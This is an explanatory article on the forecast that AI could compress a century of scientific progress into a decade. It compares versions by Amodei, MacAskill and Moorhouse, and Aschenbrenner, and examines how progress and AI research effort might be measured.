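# A century of scientific progress in a decade: the claim about AI, how it is estimated, and what limits it

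## The claim and where it comes from

"A century in a decade" is a forecast that once artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do the work of human researchers, science and technology will make about a hundred years of progress, measured at the past rate, in ten years or less. Several writers have made this claim since 2024, but they differ on what speeds up, where they start counting, and how sure they are.

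The best-known statement of the claim comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay on what might go right with AI, he predicted that AI would compress the progress human biologists would have made over the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10. He called the result the "compressed 21st century". Taken literally, his ranges imply a speed-up of between 5 and 20 times, though he uses a working figure of at least 10 times for the rate of major discoveries. He extends the prediction to neuroscience, but doubts that greater intelligence would help particle physics as much, because there is too little accelerator data to choose between the existing theories.

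Amodei argues from the history of biology, which gets perhaps one major new tool or technique a year. He thinks these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. A tiny number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, and often long after they first became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR, an immune mechanism in bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. He infers that talent limits progress more than time in the lab does. The inference has some force, but it rests on a handful of successes, and discoveries tend to look overdue in hindsight.

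In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the claim about technology as a whole. They ask the reader to imagine everything that people would discover and invent by 2125 at roughly the past century's rate of progress, and then to imagine all of it arriving within ten years. They use "technological progress" very broadly to include scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances, and their inventory of the last century includes penicillin, the transistor and population ethics. They argue that if AI multiplies the total amount of research thinking, progress should follow, though it would be faster in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and slower where experiments are slow or expensive. One of their examples of a slow field is drug development, which is a fairly central part of what Amodei expects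 to go ten times faster.

A narrower and faster version of the claim had appeared in June 2024 in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that automated AI research could probably compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which get more capability out of the same computing power. He estimates this progress at about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly a threefold gain, so a decade of it would be five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000. He assumes that a millionfold increase in research effort would speed up progress tenfold, and calls that conservative. In his scenario, the improved AI is then applied to other sciences and makes "dramatic leaps" within years.

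Two of these writers have money or position at stake. Amodei runs an AI company and concedes that such companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about benefits. Axios (2024) pointed out in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* that Aschenbrenner is an AI investor. These interests don't affect whether their arguments are sound, but they are a reason to give less weight to their guesses.

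The idea of compressed progress is older than the claim about AI. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that people misjudge the future because they expect it to resemble the present. His later essay, *Reinventing humanity*, put numbers on the idea. By his models, the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twentieth century produced about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The world would make the same amount of progress again by 2014, and again in the seven years after that. The twenty-first century as a whole would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate. By that measure, the world already matched the twentieth century's progress between 2000 and 2014, with no AI system doing the research. Few people who lived through those years would describe them that way, which suggests how much such estimates can depend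 on the unit used to measure progress.

| Version | What speeds up | Baseline | When the clock starts | Size of the speed-up | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Biology and medicine, including neuroscience | What human biologists would achieve unaided | At "powerful AI" | 50–100 years in 5–10 | A "guess" that "could very easily be wrong" |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Technology, science and ideas as a whole | The average rate of the past century | Soon after AI matches human research effort, perhaps with a lag of a few years | 100 years in 10 or fewer | "More likely than not", once AI has drawn level |
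| Aschenbrenner | AI algorithms | About half an order of magnitude of efficiency a year | When AI can do an AI researcher's whole job | 10 years in 1 or less | "Probably"; "very plausible" |
| Kurzweil, *Reinventing humanity* | Technology in general | The rate of progress in 2000 | No starting event: the acceleration is already under way | 20,000 years in 100 | "My models show"; no probability |

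### What the terms mean

The three recent versions all assume AI that *substitutes* for researchers in the thinking part of their work. It chooses a question, designs the experiment, interprets the result and decides what to try next. A program that helps a chemist analyse data faster does not qualify, because the chemist still sets the pace. Amodei says people misunderstand this point more often than any other. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that runs laboratory robots or tells human assistants which experiments to do, much as a professor directs graduate students.

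*Parity* is the point at which AI systems together contribute as much research thinking as all human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort in researcher-equivalents, the number of people working remotely who would be needed to make the same contribution. At parity, AI adds as much as the world would gain by doubling its roughly ten million human researchers. They also describe parity as AI being able to do almost all of the research-related mental work that people can do, which is a different condition. Systems that were superb at half the tasks of research and useless at the other half might, for a while, add as much as ten million people without meeting this second condition. The difference matters later on, because the half that AI cannot do would come to limit everything else.

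Amodei counts his five to ten years from the arrival of "powerful AI", by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks and to operate laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies would each run at 10 to 100 times human speed, forming what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If most of those copies did research, they would amount to tens or hundreds of millions of researcher-equivalents, well beyond parity. His period therefore starts at a higher threshold than MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade, and some of the acceleration they count would already have happened before it begins.

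The phrase *intelligence explosion* goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Aschenbrenner quotes at the start of his chapter. Good argued in 1965 that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. The first of these machines would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Aschenbrenner uses the phrase in this sense, for AI that speeds up AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse use it more loosely, for the whole surge in which AI systems overtake the smartest individuals and then ever larger groups of people.

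MacAskill and Moorhouse give a roughly even chance that Good's loop, in which better AI software yields better AI researchers and so better software again, will produce accelerating progress. Their conservative scenario leaves the loop out and still reaches a century of progress in a decade. Amodei expects AI to improve AI, but he thinks this will affect science less than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence soon become the limit. Doubting runaway self-improvement is therefore not enough to refute either argument.

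A *technology explosion* is a large and sustained increase in society's rate of technological progress. "A century in a decade" describes the claimed size of that increase. A technology explosion would not automatically follow from an intelligence explosion, because AI could become far more capable while laboratory experiments were still limited by how fast cells grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect an "industrial explosion", a rapid expansion of factories, robots and power plants, but they treat it as a further development, and their claim about technology does not depend on it.

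### When the ten years begin

None of the recent versions of the claim forecasts the ten years after its publication. MacAskill and Moorhouse say in a footnote that they mean a period starting soon after parity, not the decade from 2025. They add that progress might lag a few years behind the growth in AI research effort that causes it, which they think would delay the accelerated decade but not cancel it. If AI reached parity in 2040 and the lag were three years, the ten years would run from 2043 to 2053.

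When AI will match the best human researchers is a separate and less precise forecast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats this as likely within two decades of 2025 and possible within a few years, but the wording differs between versions. The PDF calls it fairly likely "within the coming years", while the web version has "within the coming decade or two". Amodei mostly sets the question aside. He thought in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or could take much longer. On what he calls an aggressive timeline, his list of medical advances, which includes the elimination of most cancer, would be complete 7 to 12 years after he wrote, between 2031 and 2036.

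A more recent estimate covers only the first step. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance at 60 per cent or more that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement. He calls this a reluctant conclusion in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026). If Clark is right, the timeline Aschenbrenner describes would begin about when Aschenbrenner expected. This would not mean that AI had reached parity across the sciences, because people can do nearly all AI research on a computer. A system that can train its successor may still be of little help with experiments on mice.

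When MacAskill and Moorhouse call a century of progress in a decade "more likely than not", they assume that parity arrives and that the world does not collectively agree to slow AI down. They separately judge an intelligence explosion more likely than not within this century. A reader who gave parity a 60 per cent chance, and the accelerated decade a 60 per cent chance if parity came, would give the two together a 36 per cent chance. That reader could accept the conditional claim and still think the accelerated decade will probably never happen.

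### The argument in four premises

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the most complete argument. It has four premises, each of which someone has disputed or given reason to doubt.

1. *AI research effort grows very fast, and goes on growing after parity.* MacAskill and Moorhouse extrapolate from current trends, which they put at about 25-fold a year for AI against 4 per cent for human researchers. The economists Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira doubt the starting point: they model AI that cannot replace researchers, and they consign human-level general AI to science fiction.

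2. *More research effort produces more progress, even after allowing for duplicated work and for ideas that get harder to find.* James Bradbury, a friend of Aschenbrenner, asks why the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning do not already contribute more to progress at the leading AI companies.

3. *Experiments, equipment and steps that must follow one another reduce the gain but do not cancel it.* The economist Phil Trammell suggested a model in which a growing workforce runs out of tasks that it can do in parallel, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that on this model their case "no longer seems clear".

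4. *Fast progress in some fields makes up for slow progress in others.* The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones have analysed a difficulty known as Baumol's cost disease: a sector whose productivity races ahead can shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did, so that its gains count for less and less in the total.

Amodei says the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias have also raised doubts about the third premise. Both have raised the worry that real-world data and social obstacles already set the speed of progress, so better-than-human intelligence would add very little. Amodei does not believe that either of them fully holds this view. He argues that intelligence is heavily constrained by such things at first but gradually finds ways around them, for instance by developing cell cultures that can be used instead of animal experiments. He accepts that some delays are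 unavoidable, because some experiments take a fixed amount of time and some must come before others. He is therefore "very skeptical" of getting a hundred years of progress in one year, though he is open to a thousand years in five to ten.

The versions do not depend on these premises equally. Slow laboratory work threatens Aschenbrenner's version least, because his field doesn't use laboratories. He worries most about computing power, because a million times more automated researchers would still have to share the same machines for their experiments. Amodei makes his prediction about one science, so he doesn't need to average across fields. But living cells, animals and patients set much of the pace in that science, and if the limits in the third premise prove stubborn, progress in other fields can't make up the shortfall. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a century's worth of progress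 could still happen with no advance at all in medicine or high-energy physics, provided that mathematics, computer science and the fields that rely on simulation moved far enough. This makes their claim more robust, but it also requires them to add up progress in mathematics and progress in medicine on a single scale.

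## What "a century of progress" could measure

MacAskill and Moorhouse use *total factor productivity* (TFP), or output per unit of combined labour and capital, as the scale for their arithmetic. Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they take the growth of output, subtract what extra work and equipment can account for, and call the rest TFP growth. Suppose output grows by 2.85 per cent in a year, while hours of work rise by 1 per cent and capital by 3 per cent. With weights of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for capital, the added inputs account for 1.6 percentage points, so TFP has grown by 1.25 per cent. The economist Robert Gordon (2016), in *Off Its Pinnacle*, calls this remainder the best available proxy for the effect of innovation on growth.

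In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse define a century of progress as the improvement in technology over a hundred years in which the number of researchers keeps growing by about 4 per cent a year, close to its average between 1930 and 2015. In their model, total factor productivity (TFP) then grows by 1.25 per cent a year, which multiplies it by about 3.5 over the century (1.0125¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.46). To make the same gain in ten years, TFP would have to grow by roughly 13 per cent a year (1.132¹⁰ ≈ 3.46).

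Gordon (2018), in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*, did a similar calculation for a threefold speed-up, smaller than the tenfold one that a century of progress in a decade would require. The economic historian Joel Mokyr had predicted that technology could change life in the foreseeable future as much as it had in the 150 years since the American Civil War. Gordon took "foreseeable" to mean 50 years. He calculated that output per hour would have to grow by 6 per cent a year, three times its average since 1865, and called that astounding.

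At the 4 per cent annual growth in the definition, the research workforce would be 50 times larger after a century, rising from today's ten million researchers to half a billion. MacAskill and Moorhouse note elsewhere that population growth, now about 1 per cent a year and falling, ultimately limits the supply of researchers. By their equation, if the number of researchers grew by 1 per cent a year, TFP would only double over the century, and matching that in a decade would require TFP growth of about 7 per cent a year. A century of progress "at the past rate" is therefore a much higher bar than the progress people would probably make in a century without AI. Amodei uses the lower bar when he compares AI with what human biologists would achieve unaided.

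### What TFP leaves out

TFP also moves for reasons that have nothing to do with technology. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series shows American TFP growing by 1.1 per cent in the year to mid-2026. After an adjustment for how hard firms were working their staff and machines, it fell by 0.42 per cent, though American technology presumably did not get worse. Ten years of 13 per cent growth would be hard to mistake for this noise, but a smaller acceleration could take years to confirm. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used a statistical model to estimate the chance that the United States had entered a high-growth period, and got 57 per cent using output per hour and 21 per cent using TFP. The gap may exist because output per hour rises whenever firms buy their workers more equipment, and firms had been investing heavily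 in AI.

The larger problem is that TFP is calculated from gross domestic product (GDP), which leaves out much of what people gain from technology. Gordon lists clean running water, indoor bathrooms and the fall in infant deaths among the gains that GDP largely missed. Price statistics also missed gains from cars, which the American consumer price index did not include until 1936. Smartphones raise the same problem now, since people mostly use them for things that firms do not sell. Gordon reports that most estimates of these unmeasured benefits would offset less than 0.1 percentage points of the slowdown in productivity growth after 2006, though one plausible estimate reaches 0.6. He thinks the statistics missed more before 1970 than after.

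A proof of a famous theorem that nobody has a use for adds nothing to TFP. It would still count as progress under the broader definition in MacAskill and Moorhouse's main text, which lists Gödel's incompleteness theorems among the past century's achievements. They respond to the problem of slow laboratories by arguing that mathematics, computer science and theoretical economics could supply a century of progress even if medicine made no progress. That could be right under the broad definition, but under the TFP definition the mathematics counts only once someone uses it to produce something.

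### Counting discoveries, papers and patents

A list of discoveries can include the theorem, but someone has to decide what else to include and how much weight to give each entry. Amodei counts perhaps one major tool or technique a year in biology, so a century in a decade would mean about ten a year. Whether a future technique is as important as CRISPR is a matter of judgement, and no one can repeat a discovery for comparison. The physicist's blog post *Science slow down* (2025) points out that people can discover quantum mechanics only once, and that doing so doesn't guarantee further discoveries on that scale. It adds that people are bad at judging rare events and do not always recognise a breakthrough when it happens.

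The breadth of advances matters as well as their number. The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology, argues in a discussion of Gordon's work that a revolution in one area of the economy is smaller than several revolutions happening at once across the whole economy. By that test, a decade that transformed mathematics and software but left transport, housing and medicine unchanged would fall short of the century after 1870, however many entries it added to the list.

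Papers and patents are easier to count, but the counts are a poor measure of importance. According to Gordon, the number of patents the United States issued rose by 27.9 per cent between 2006 and 2016, faster than in earlier decades, while productivity grew more slowly than in any other decade on record. The number of papers can also grow without much progress.

Some researchers try to correct for this by measuring how *disruptive* a work is. The best-known measure, the CD index, gives a paper a high score if later papers cite it without citing the earlier work it drew on, as though it had made that work unnecessary. *Below the Surface* (2026), citing a 2023 study by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, reports that average disruptiveness fell by around 90 per cent for papers between 1945 and 2010, and 80 per cent for patents between 1980 and 2010.

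*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 105 studies, most of which report a decline in disruptiveness. Some of these don't use citations. One analysis of patent texts found that disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. The survey is not neutral, because the team includes Park, Leahey and Funk and searched mainly among works that cite four papers, two of them by team members. Critics have argued that the decline is an artifact of papers with no recorded references, which Park and colleagues dispute in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). Another critical study found trends "at the level of noise" between 1995 and 2015, after the steepest part of the reported fall.

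For the baseline, though, the total matters more than the average. Publishing many more routine papers can lower the average while the number of important ones stays the same. That seems to have happened, since a study of 41 million papers in the catalogue by Wu and colleagues found that the yearly number of highly disruptive papers had been stable for six decades. If so, science has not slowed in absolute terms, and a century of major papers is about the same number whichever recent decades are used to set the rate. Nolan, introducing a book on AI in science for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, draws the same distinction, claiming that each advance takes more and more effort but not that progress has slowed.

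### Lives, crops and chips

Another approach is to measure what research does for people, most obviously through life expectancy. By Gordon's figures, life expectancy at birth in the United States rose from 45 years in 1870 to 72 in 1970. To repeat that gain in a decade, it would have to rise by an average of 2.7 years every year.

But life expectancy depends on much besides science. Between 1961 and 2015 it rose by 15.5 years in Japan and only 8.4 in the United States, though both are rich countries with access to much the same medical knowledge. Gordon links the poor American record partly to deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide among less educated white people. Some outcomes are also so close to their limit that past gains cannot be repeated. American infant mortality fell from about 100 deaths per 1,000 births in 1900 to about 20 in 1970 and a little under 6 today, according to the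 writer Freddie deBoer in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*.

Measures for a single field avoid some of these complications. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a century brings 50 doublings, and fitting them into a decade would require one about every ten weeks. However, engineers can also improve chips by cutting their energy use or stacking their parts in three dimensions, and a count of transistors per unit of area may miss both. Crop yields also miss some improvements. Almost all American maize is genetically modified to survive a common weedkiller, which saves farmers money on weeding, but yield per acre does not include that saving. Nolan takes both examples from experts who warn against judging a field by one number.

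Drug development shows how far two measures of one field can diverge. Between 1950 and 2010, tools such as DNA sequencing and computer-aided drug design spread widely or became far cheaper, but the number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold. Jack Scannell, whose analysis Nolan summarises, attributes much of the decline to the growing stock of cheap older drugs, which any new drug has to beat to be worth selling. Approvals per dollar therefore reflect the market for drugs as well as the science.

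### Which century?

MacAskill and Moorhouse take the century from 1925 to 2025 as their model. *Tech Slowdown Threatens the American Dream* (2016) reports Gordon's estimates of American TFP, which grew by 1.89 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970, by 0.57 per cent until 1994, by 1.03 per cent until 2004 and by 0.4 per cent in the following decade. Growth over the whole period averaged about 1.3 per cent a year, so the 1.25 per cent baseline is reasonable as an average, but more than three-quarters of the compound growth came in the first 50 years. *Long-run TFP Growth* (Cette, Fernald and Mojon, 2020) documents a persistent slowdown across the United States, the euro area, Britain and Japan.

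Gordon regards 1870 to 1970 as the special century, when electric light, the internal combustion engine and clean water changed daily life beyond recognition. deBoer similarly argues that a time traveller from 1926 would barely recognise the world of 1976, but that one from 1976 would soon feel at home in 2026. This comparison is an impression rather than a measurement, and it gives little weight to anything that happens on a screen. Still, it shows why a reader who imagines the telephone and the aeroplane arriving within ten years has a much bigger change in mind than one who imagines progress since 1976 compressed into a decade.

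In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon argues that TFP rises by a constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. In his account, American TFP has gained 2.45 per cent of its 1947 level every year since then, so progress has not slowed, although each year's gain is a smaller percentage of a larger base. He fitted both patterns to data from 1947 to 1983 and forecast the years up to 2019, and the constant-amount forecast was much closer. Across 23 countries since 1890, ten-year forecasts that assumed compounding had errors 30 to 60 per cent larger than those that assumed constant gains.

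If Philippon is right, another hundred years at the past rate would not quite double American TFP. His model allows faster growth, because the yearly increase can change when a major technology spreads, as it did around 1930 after electrification. But its baseline is much lower, as the table shows.

| Baseline | TFP growth a year | TFP after 100 years | Yearly growth needed to match it in 10 years |
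|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1920–70 (Gordon) | 1.89% | 6.5 times higher | 21% |
| United States since 1947, compounding (Philippon) | 1.45% | 4.2 times | 15% |
| Definition by MacAskill and Moorhouse | 1.25% | 3.5 times | 13% |
| The same equation, with researchers growing by 1% a year | Falls from 1.25% to about 0.5% | 2.0 times | 7% |
| United States since 1947, constant yearly step (Philippon) | Falls from about 0.8% to 0.5% | 1.8 times | 6% |
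| United States, 2004–14 (Gordon) | 0.4% | 1.5 times | 4% |

### Discovery, invention and diffusion

The choice of century also depends on whether one counts new knowledge or its use. *Discovery* is finding something out, *invention* is turning knowledge into a device or method that works, and *diffusion* is the spread of that device or method into ordinary life. Invention and diffusion can be a century apart. Nolan dates the solar photovoltaic cell to 1883, but most of the growth in solar power came in the twenty-first century. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the world's installed solar capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold since 1976.

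The spread of existing inventions can produce fast measured growth, even without new ones. Output per hour in Western Europe rose by 4.76 per cent a year between 1950 and 1970, nearly twice the American rate. Gordon attributes this to postwar rebuilding and the late adoption of inventions that had already raised American productivity between 1920 and 1950.

A drug that AI discovers in 2044 but regulators approve in 2051 would count as a discovery in 2044. It could not affect life expectancy until doctors prescribed it, and it might never add much to TFP, because GDP does not include the value of a longer life.

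If AI multiplied discoveries and inventions tenfold for a decade, but regulators, builders and hospitals put them to use only twice as fast as before, the decade would contain a century of discovery and 20 years of diffusion. If TFP grew by the baseline 1.25 per cent for each of those years of diffusion, it would rise by 28 per cent over the decade, or about 2.5 per cent a year. That would be faster than in the best half-century in Gordon's American figures, but far below 13 per cent.

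The fixed lag that MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for would only move the productivity gains to a slightly later decade. But if society can adopt new technology only so fast, the gains will spread over several decades, and TFP may not rise by a century's worth in any ten-year period. Unlike their claim about ideas and inventions, their claim about TFP therefore requires adoption to speed up about as much as research does.

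### When a fast-growing sector shrinks

Even rapid diffusion in some parts of the economy might have little effect on the total, because of Baumol's cost disease. When a sector becomes more productive, its prices tend to fall, and if people don't want much more of what it sells, they spend a smaller share of their money on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge in a footnote that, because of this, one can't simply average progress across fields to get TFP growth over time.

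Suppose an economy spends $50 on software and $50 on care, and people always want the two in the same proportions. If software becomes ten times cheaper to produce and care does not change, the same basket costs $55 instead of $100, and overall productivity rises 1.8-fold. Software is then only 9 per cent of spending, so a second tenfold improvement cuts the cost to $50.50 and raises productivity by just 9 per cent. Even if software became free, the economy's productivity would only double, and the definition requires a 3.5-fold rise. With fixed proportions, that rise is impossible if the sectors that don't improve start with more than 29 per cent of spending, however much the others improve.

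People are usually more flexible than that, and buy more of what gets cheaper. If they kept spending half their money on software, a 12-fold improvement in software would be enough for a century of TFP growth. A small sector can also contribute a lot to growth for a while. The Cato Institute reports that information technology producers made up only 2.5 per cent of American output after the war, but accounted for most TFP growth after the 1970s slowdown. But that growth was slow. A sector of that size with a constant share of spending would have to raise its productivity about 140-fold every year to raise the whole economy's by 13 per cent.

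## Counting AI systems as researchers

AI's research effort has to be converted into researcher-equivalents before it can be added to that of the world's ten million human researchers. One way is to estimate how many AI researchers a company's computers could run at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) does this for OpenAI.

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. To find how many tokens make up a researcher's working day, they looked at AI research tasks on which models ran for up to eight hours, and found an average of about 500,000 tokens a run. Dividing ten trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range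 of 2 million to 200 million.

Chan and colleagues' central estimate is that OpenAI's hardware could run 20 million AI researchers, twice the world's human research workforce, if there were models as good as expert researchers that cost about as much to run as current ones. The 500,000 tokens are what a model writes in a day of work on a task, whether or not it finishes.

### How the count grows 25-fold a year

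MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument depends less on the size of this workforce than on its growth, which they estimate by multiplying two trends in *inference*, or running a model after it has been trained. They estimate that models become about 10 times cheaper to run each year at a given level of ability. Their main evidence is that OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04 per million. They also estimate that the computing power available for inference grows about 2.5-fold a year, mostly from sales of Nvidia chips. If AI companies used both gains to run more copies of equally able models, the number of copies could grow 25-fold each year.

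MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI effort is growing at least 600 times faster than the human research workforce, the ratio of 2,400 per cent annual growth to 4 per cent. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio of about 80, since at these rates AI effort doubles every 11 weeks and human effort every 18 years.

They think 25 is probably too low, because companies can also use better training to make each AI researcher smarter. Also counting the improvements that companies make to a model after its main training would raise the figure to 75. However, one of their footnotes gives a reason to go lower. In the main text, they support the 10-fold yearly fall in running costs by saying that doubling *effective training compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, roughly halves the cost of running a model of given ability. In the footnote, they reason that halving the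 cost of running a language model would take four times as much effective training compute. Effective training compute grows about 10-fold a year, so by the footnote's rule running costs would fall only 3.2-fold, and AI effort would grow about 8-fold a year.

For the decade after parity, they offer two scenarios. In the conservative one, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and AI does not set off self-sustaining improvement in its own software. Algorithms still become 2.5 times more efficient each year and inference computing power doubles, so AI research effort grows 5-fold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. In the aggressive scenario, training runs keep growing and AI does set off self-sustaining improvement in its software. AI research effort then grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred trillion-fold over the decade.

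A few pages later, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the low-case increase as "ten billion-fold", a thousand times the figure in their table. The table is right, since ten successive fivefold increases multiply to just under ten million. The mistake exaggerates their margin but doesn't overturn their argument, because a ten-million-fold increase is still far above the roughly 600-fold increase in total research effort that their model requires.

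### The inputs in 2026

The price of AI at a fixed level of ability has kept falling. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that prices up to early 2025 fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Epoch warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last. By September 2026, it put the fall at 13-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, cites an estimate of 5-fold to 10-fold. A fall of 10-fold a year therefore remains a good description of prices.

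But falling prices reflect more than efficiency. Genewein and colleagues point out that prices also fall because hardware improves and companies compete. Hardware delivers about 1.5 times more computing per dollar each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse seem to count this gain twice, because better chips both lower the price of a token and account for part of the 2.5-fold growth in computing power. Genewein and colleagues conservatively put the gain from algorithms alone at about 3-fold a year.

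Computing power has grown about as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed, or faster. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A newer Epoch index accounts for memory and the connections between chips, which affect how well hardware runs *agents*, AI systems that work through long tasks by themselves. By that index, capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

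| Input | MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), change a year | 2026 figures, change a year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power in the largest training runs | 4.5 times more | 5 times (Epoch AI) |
| Algorithmic efficiency in training | 3 times | 3 to 6 times (Genewein and colleagues) |
| Price of AI at a fixed level of ability | 10 times lower | 5 to 13 times lower (Genewein and colleagues) |
| Efficiency of running a model, from algorithms alone | Not separated from price | About 3 times (Genewein and colleagues) |
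| Computing power for running models | 2.5 times more | 2.6 times, or 4.6 times for agents (Epoch AI) |

If the 3-fold gain from algorithms is multiplied by 2.6, the number of AI researchers grows about 8-fold a year. If it is multiplied by 4.6, the number grows about 14-fold. Dividing the 13-fold fall in price by the 1.5-fold hardware gain, then multiplying by 2.6, gives about 22-fold, although some of the fall in price comes from competition between sellers. The original estimate of 25-fold therefore looks somewhat high, but all three results are above the conservative scenario's 5-fold.

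All of these figures concern tokens or benchmark scores, but a researcher-equivalent has to complete research tasks. Many newer models reason at length before they answer, so a cheaper token doesn't guarantee a cheaper result. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tried to track the price per completed task by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests. It estimated that the price had risen since April 2025, but the uncertainty ranged from a substantial fall to a much larger rise. It had token counts only from July and August 2026, which it applied to every earlier month, and its data covered only 14 of the 87 relevant models. It therefore remains unclear whether the price of a completed task is rising or falling.

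Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices halved about every 13 months for the cheapest class of models and every 19 months for the middle class, but showed almost no trend for the best models. Reasoning models cost about 31 times as much as others on average. These findings are consistent with the much faster falls above, because Epoch held ability fixed, while Du followed classes of model whose abilities kept improving. They suggest that the first AI able to do a researcher's whole job may be expensive, and that the rapid price falls would come afterwards, as cheaper models caught up with it.

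Those cheaper models may also be worse than their scores suggest. Companies often make them by *distillation*, training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI reports that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and that they do disproportionately well on benchmarks. However, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a person, and counted only cases where the AI cost less than a set fraction of a human's pay. Even with strict limits on cost, the length doubled about every three months. But at any given length, AI may succeed mostly on the tasks that are cheap for it, which would make the trend look better than it is.

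### When AI improves its own software

The two post-parity scenarios differ mainly in whether a *software feedback loop* takes hold, which is Good's loop running without extra hardware. Many technologies help improve themselves a little. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the 1959 Xerox 914 photocopier, which must have saved time for the Xerox engineers working on the next photocopier. The gain was far too small to sustain itself. AI might be different because it could take over all of the research, but even then each round of improvement might be smaller than the last.

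Economists describe the balance with a number, r, called the returns to research effort. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour, and software improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at the same time, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. Once AI does all the research, doubling the quality of the software doubles the research labour, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, continues at a steady rate if r equals 1, and gradually slows if r is below 1.

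Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, about the recent rate, AI progress would be ten times faster after roughly 17 months, and a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks.

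This result holds only if r stays at that level and nothing else slows progress. The estimates of r are weak. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent range includes values well below 1, at which the loop would die out. The historical data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill attribute to researchers may have come from the extra computing power. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also give reasons why the true value could be higher, including that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training.

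The 17-month figure depends on both λ and r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as though researchers helped one another more than they got in one another's way. For research in general, MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, which makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Repeating the calculation with a λ of 0.75 and the same r gives about two and a half years. That would still be very fast, but the result depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well.

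Training time could be a tighter limit. By the end of those 17 months, software quality would be doubling every two weeks, yet training a leading model can take three months or more. Most of the later gains would have to come from improving existing models instead of training new ones, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go. AI researchers would also need computing power for experiments, and the evidence is mixed on how much. The team includes senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both trying to automate AI research, but it does not claim that the loop has started. It says productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the necessary level, though they are probably getting close.

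### AlphaFold as a test of the unit

Researcher-equivalents are easier to judge when AI has already done a lot of scientific work. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. It has predicted more than 200 million structures. Previously, researchers had to work out each one by experiment. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have taken 80 years and 300 billion research-hours to produce what AlphaFold did in one year.

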